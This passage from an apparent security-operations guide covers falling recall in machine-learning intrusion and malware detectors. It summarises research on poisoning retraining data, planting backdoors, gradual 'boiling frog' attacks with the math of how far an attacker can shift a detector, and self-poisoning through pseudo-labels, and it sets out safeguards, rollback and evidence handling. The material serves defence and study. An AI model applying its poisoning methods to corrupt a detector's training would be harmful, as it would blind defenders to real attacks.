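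When the attacks really are new, retraining on recent examples may fix a shift in the features the model already uses, but it can't add a feature the model lacks. *Is It Overkill?*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, compares the effects of these two problems.

Poisoned retraining data is the hardest cause to confirm, because each monthly version also differs from the last for legitimate reasons. If recall fell at one point and stayed low, a team that has kept its last 12 versions can find the first version with low recall in four tests. It tests a version from the middle, then one from the middle of whichever half contains the fall, and so on. The team can then search the training data added for the first version with low recall.

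This search would miss poisoning that doesn't lower recall on ordinary inputs. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in network-flow detectors by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data, and the detectors still performed almost normally on clean inputs. To diagnose such a model, they make limited changes to its inputs to find which features matter to the trigger, and compare its behaviour with a distilled baseline's (a model trained to imitate another). The comparison depends on the quality of the baseline, which could inherit the fault if it learned from the same poisoned examples.

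Two causes can occur together, so the SOC should repeat the four runs after any repair. A partial recovery, such as from 70% to 85%, means that something else is still wrong.

### Retraining as a way in

Retraining is the usual remedy for decay, but it gives an attacker who can add examples to the training data a regular opportunity to change the model without touching its files.

*Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) tested a poisoning attack on a boosted-tree malware detector that takes in files from an outside feed. The researchers altered working malware, for instance by adding entries to the list of functions that a Windows program imports. In the most damaging case, with a poisoning rate of 2.85% and the altered files labelled harmless, recall fell from 94.7% to 86.0%. Performance stayed stable when the same kind of file arrived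 with the correct label, so for this attack, protecting the labels matters more than keeping the files out.

A SOC that counts only false alarms would wrongly conclude that the model had improved, because the false-positive rate fell from 3.2% to 0.9%. The model still ranked malware above harmless files almost as well as before, but the alert threshold had risen from 0.60 to 0.79. Much of the lost recall therefore seems to come from the stricter threshold, which the training process chose because of the poisoned data. The test used a reduced set of 12,500 files and a single round of poisoning, so the size of the effect may differ in a real product.

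Choosing training samples by how unusual they look can help an attacker. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) describes a scenario in which the defender retrains on the samples that have drifted most. The attacker submits harmless files that carry a trigger, as in the attack Severi and colleagues studied, and only those that look most drifted enter the training set. An attacker who knows the selection rule can make files that meet it.

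Many models that learn continually keep a replay buffer, a stored sample of old examples that they are retrained on at each update so that they don't forget them. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that every later update relies on this buffer, so one corrupted entry can keep doing harm. Rolling back the weights without cleaning the buffer would let the next update bring the fault back.

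### Slow poisoning

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) tested the gradual attack on anomaly detectors that Axelsson had warned of, and called it a "Boiling Frog" attack. The detector learned the main patterns of variation in a backbone network's traffic and flagged traffic that didn't fit them. The attacker planned to flood a victim along one route, and prepared by sending extra, uneven traffic along it. The detector retrained every week, and came to treat large swings on that route as normal.

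Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of attacks. When the attacker's extra traffic raised the average load on the affected links by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% of attacks after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%. The system removed anything it had flagged from the next week's training data, but on the slower schedules this removed only about 5% of the attacker's extra traffic.

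Rubinstein and colleagues simulated these weeks of traffic because the network in their six months of real data changed so much that the detector didn't work consistently from one week to the next, even without an attacker. The simulation was meant to be an easy case for the detector, which makes the result more worrying. It also doesn't show how well a defender could pick out the attack on a network that really is changing. As a defence, they replaced the detector's measure of variation with one based on medians, which a few extreme values hardly affect, and found the detector much harder to poison.

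The amount of traffic an attacker needs depends on how the detector forgets. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a simple detector that accepts any event within a distance r of the average of past events. The attacker sends events just inside that distance, always in the direction of the planned attack, and each one pulls the average towards it. Suppose each new event has a fixed weight of 1/n, so that old events gradually fade. Each of the attacker's events then moves the average by r/n, and moving it by D times r takes

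$$m = nD$$

events. If the detector instead starts with n events and remembers everything, each new event counts for less than the one before, and the number is about

$$m \approx n\left(e^{D} - 1\right)$$

With n = 10,000 and D = 5, the attacker needs 50,000 events in the first case and almost 1.5 million in the second. But a detector that never discards old data also adapts very slowly to legitimate changes, so few SOCs could use one.

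Those formulas assume that the attacker sends all the new events. Kloft and Laskov prove that limiting the attacker's share of the traffic puts a ceiling on the damage. In the fixed-weight version, harmless events pull the average back, and the two forces balance on average when

$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

where ν is the attacker's share. With 10% of the traffic, the attacker can move the average by only 0.11 times r, however long the attack lasts. With 90%, the figure is 9. An intruder in the accounts department controls a tiny share of the company's traffic but perhaps most of what one workstation sends at night. A detector that learns a separate normal for each machine is therefore easier to poison than one that learns from many machines together. The balance also assumes that the detector keeps learning from all harmless events. As the average moves away from them, it may start to flag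 them, and these false alarms can give the attack away.

Attackers can also cause false alarms deliberately. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), a study of detectors that keep training while they run, distinguishes poisoning that hides an attack from poisoning that makes the detector flag valid data. If a SOC responds to a large number of these false alarms by raising the alert threshold, it helps the attacker by making the detector more likely to miss real attacks.

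### Models that learn from their own verdicts

Labels are scarce, so some systems train on the model's own high-confidence verdicts, called pseudo-labels. If the model labels an attack as harmless with high confidence, the next version is trained on that error and repeats it with more confidence.

DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector, updated itself using pseudo-labels, which are labels taken from its own predictions. In *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) removed sources of bias from its original evaluation and found that, even without an attacker, it soon degraded "as the model poisons itself". They built a more robust version, but *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) reports that it also deteriorated rapidly when it relied only on pseudo-labels.

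Alam and colleagues reduce the problem in three ways. They set separate confidence limits for malware and harmless files, because the model's confidence falls faster for malware. They keep the original labelled examples in every round of training, and they blend pairs of examples to make the model's confidence more accurate. Their method did better than its competitors on five datasets of Android, Windows and PDF files. Li and Bertino (2025) report in *LFreeDA* that their method, which uses no new labels, matched leading methods that had 300 correct ones. This is encouraging for teams that can't label anything. But Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day. At that rate, 300 labels take about four days, so most SOCs should label the files themselves instead of relying on the model's own labels.

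A team can create the same loop without meaning to. According to the record for flow-classifier 3.2, the team treated every connection outside the analysts' closed cases as harmless. At 70% recall, this labelling would add 30 missed attacks a day from the example network to the training data as harmless traffic, or 900 in a month.

Labels from other companies' scanners can be circular too. In 2010 the security company Kaspersky created 20 harmless files, added fake detections for ten of them to its own scanner, and uploaded the files to VirusTotal. Within ten days, up to 14 other vendors also detected files from the fake set, though several detected only one or two, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010). WeLiveSecurity belongs to ESET, a competitor that was not among the 14. Kaspersky told SecurityWeek that it wanted to draw attention to vendors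 that block files only because others do. It also claimed that an unknown party's bad uploads to VirusTotal had caused false alarms in its own products in 2012.

The experiment is small and old, but later evidence supports its result. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues rescanned 14,423 files daily with 65 engines for more than a year and found groups of engines whose verdicts were too closely linked to count as independent. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) cites this work as finding that label copying is widespread in the industry. Shared licensing is another possible reason, since products that license the same engine also change their verdicts together. Whatever the reason, a team that collects labels should count each linked group as one vote.

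### Safeguards and what they cost

Each safeguard makes poisoning harder by slowing down or restricting what the model learns.

| Safeguard | What it helps against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed labels: an example waits, say, 30 days before training | Early mistakes that scanners or analysts later correct | The model learns about new attacks a month late |
| Quarantined data: new examples stay apart until they pass checks | Mislabelled or crudely altered files | Clean examples wait too, especially unfamiliar ones |
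| Fixed reference set: attacks that no version ever trains on | Gradual loss of old detections | Someone must add newer sets, because the old one can't measure recall on newer attacks |
| Limit on change per update | A sudden shift caused by one poisoned batch | Real changes take several updates or need a person's approval |

If retraining would catch 5 more attacks a day on the example network, a 30-day delay means 150 more missed attacks, or fewer if hand-written rules catch some of them.

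Waiting doesn't settle every label. Zhu and colleagues found that after 50 days, only 9.37% of files kept the same verdicts from all 65 engines for the rest of the study. With the five steadiest engines, 95% of files settled by day 77. More than half of all changes reversed the next day, so scanning on three consecutive days would filter out many of them. Requiring several engines to agree also made the combined label steadier, though that label can still be wrong.

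Dolejš and colleagues used a quarantine check that admitted a file only if three models, each examining different aspects of it, all agreed. The check stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered files, but those were not the files that had reduced recall the most. It admitted 84.5% of clean data, so on a feed of 100,000 clean files a day, 15,500 would wait for an analyst, far more than any team could examine. In practice the team would discard most of them, probably including many of the novel files that the model most needs.

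A limit on change doesn't stop slow poisoning if the team compares each version only with the one before. Traffic that grows by 5% a week never exceeds a 10% weekly limit, yet it doubles in about 14 weeks. A model that loses one point of recall with each monthly version could pass every release test and be 12 points worse after a year. The team should also compare each new version with a fixed older one, say from a year earlier. When the total change exceeds a second limit, someone should look for a legitimate change in the network that explains it.

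### What to run during the repair

Restoring the previous version is usually the quickest fix, and the staged release should have left it ready to use. But the previous version may be unsafe for the same reason as the current one. Poisoned examples may have entered the training data months before anyone noticed a fall in performance, or both versions may derive from a parent model with a backdoor. The previous version may also need a library with a known security hole, or be so old that it misses most current attacks.

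The SOC should choose the newest version that passes the fixed reference set and predates the earliest suspect data. If no such version exists, or if the provider of a hosted model has retired it, the SOC has to use hand-written rules, a second detector, or both. It can also reduce what needs detecting, for example by blocking large transfers abroad from the accounts department until the model is back in service.

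The cause determines whether the faulty model can keep running beside the fallback. A model that has merely decayed to 70% recall still catches attacks that a second detector misses, so it can keep adding alerts. The SOC should take a tampered model off the network because its files may also run an attacker's code. If the SOC suspects a backdoor but has verified the files and feature code, it can keep using the model under the earlier rule that the model may only add alerts.

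An untested fallback may not work when the SOC needs it. Once a quarter, the SOC can count how many seeded attacks still raise alerts when it ignores the main detector's output. If the rules and second detector catch 120 of 200, the SOC knows that an outage would leave it with about 60% recall on attacks of that kind, and can plan for more manual searching.

### Re-examining nine days of traffic

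After any repair or rollback, the SOC still has to rescore the events that the faulty version handled. Suppose the version record shows that a suspect version ran for 9 days on the example network, which produces 10 million events a day. The SOC rescores all 90 million stored events with a trusted version. The two versions are closely related, and their results differ on only 1 event in 10,000, which leaves 9,000 to review. At a minute each, the review takes 150 hours, or about four weeks' work for one analyst. Grouping events that share an address or an unusual value should shorten the review.

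Analysts should start with the events that only the trusted version flagged, because the events that only the suspect version flagged have already raised alerts. At 100 attacks a day, the nine days contained 900 attacks. If the trusted version has 95% recall and the suspect version 70%, they flag 855 and 630 of those attacks, so the 9,000 events include at least 225 attacks that the suspect version missed.

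Rescoring with the trusted version would still miss about 45 of the 900 attacks. If that version shares a backdoor with the suspect one, both will miss the attacks that exploit it, which matter most, so the SOC should also rescore with an independent detector. That would produce far more disagreements, perhaps over 100,000, and the SOC might have to limit this second pass to its most important machines.

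The calculation depends on the version log and the stored connection records. If the SOC doesn't log versions and last checked the installed files 100 days ago, it can't tell whether the exposure lasted nine days or all 100. It would have to rescore a billion events and review about 100,000 disagreements, which would take one analyst most of a year. If it had never checked the files, the period to re-examine would start on the day of installation. A SOC that deletes its connection records after a week couldn't fully re-examine even the nine days.

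Each missed attack that the review finds is an ordinary security incident and doesn't end on the ninth day. An intruder who got in on day three may have created an account and may still be using it in ways that a working detector wouldn't flag.

### Whom to tell and what evidence to keep

One person should lead the response. Zhang and colleagues assign incident response in their SecMLOps framework to a dedicated engineer who knows both security operations and machine learning. A small SOC may have nobody in that role, but it can name a lead in the model's record before anything goes wrong.

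That person should tell the following people, roughly in this order:

- the owners of the systems that the detector was protecting, so that they can look for damage
- other teams that use the same model, parent model or training data
- the vendor, hosting company or repository the model came from, with the digests and the times of the first misses
- the legal and privacy staff, who have to decide whether the organisation must notify customers, regulators or the police

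Legal staff need to hear about the problem early, even if the cause is still uncertain, because some reporting deadlines are short. Until the repair is complete, details of what the detector misses should go only to people who can act on them. If the SOC suspects an insider or an intruder in its own systems, it should communicate over a channel the suspect can't read.

The SOC should keep the evidence in storage that the accounts running the model can't change, and record a digest of each item and the name of whoever collected it:

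- the files that were running, including the feature code, threshold and rules, even if they turn out to match the approved ones
- the version record for the whole period, with the chain digests that the SOC stored elsewhere
- the original connection records, which may need an exception from the normal deletion schedule
- the training data and replay buffer, with the source and arrival date of each example
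- access logs for the machines that train, store and release models
- for a hosted model, the saved prompts and answers, and any messages from the provider
- a dated list of what the responders did, so that nobody later mistakes their changes for the attacker's

Poisoned examples belong in this store too. A team that deletes them from the training data without keeping a copy loses the best way to find out who submitted them and whether the same source supplied anything else.
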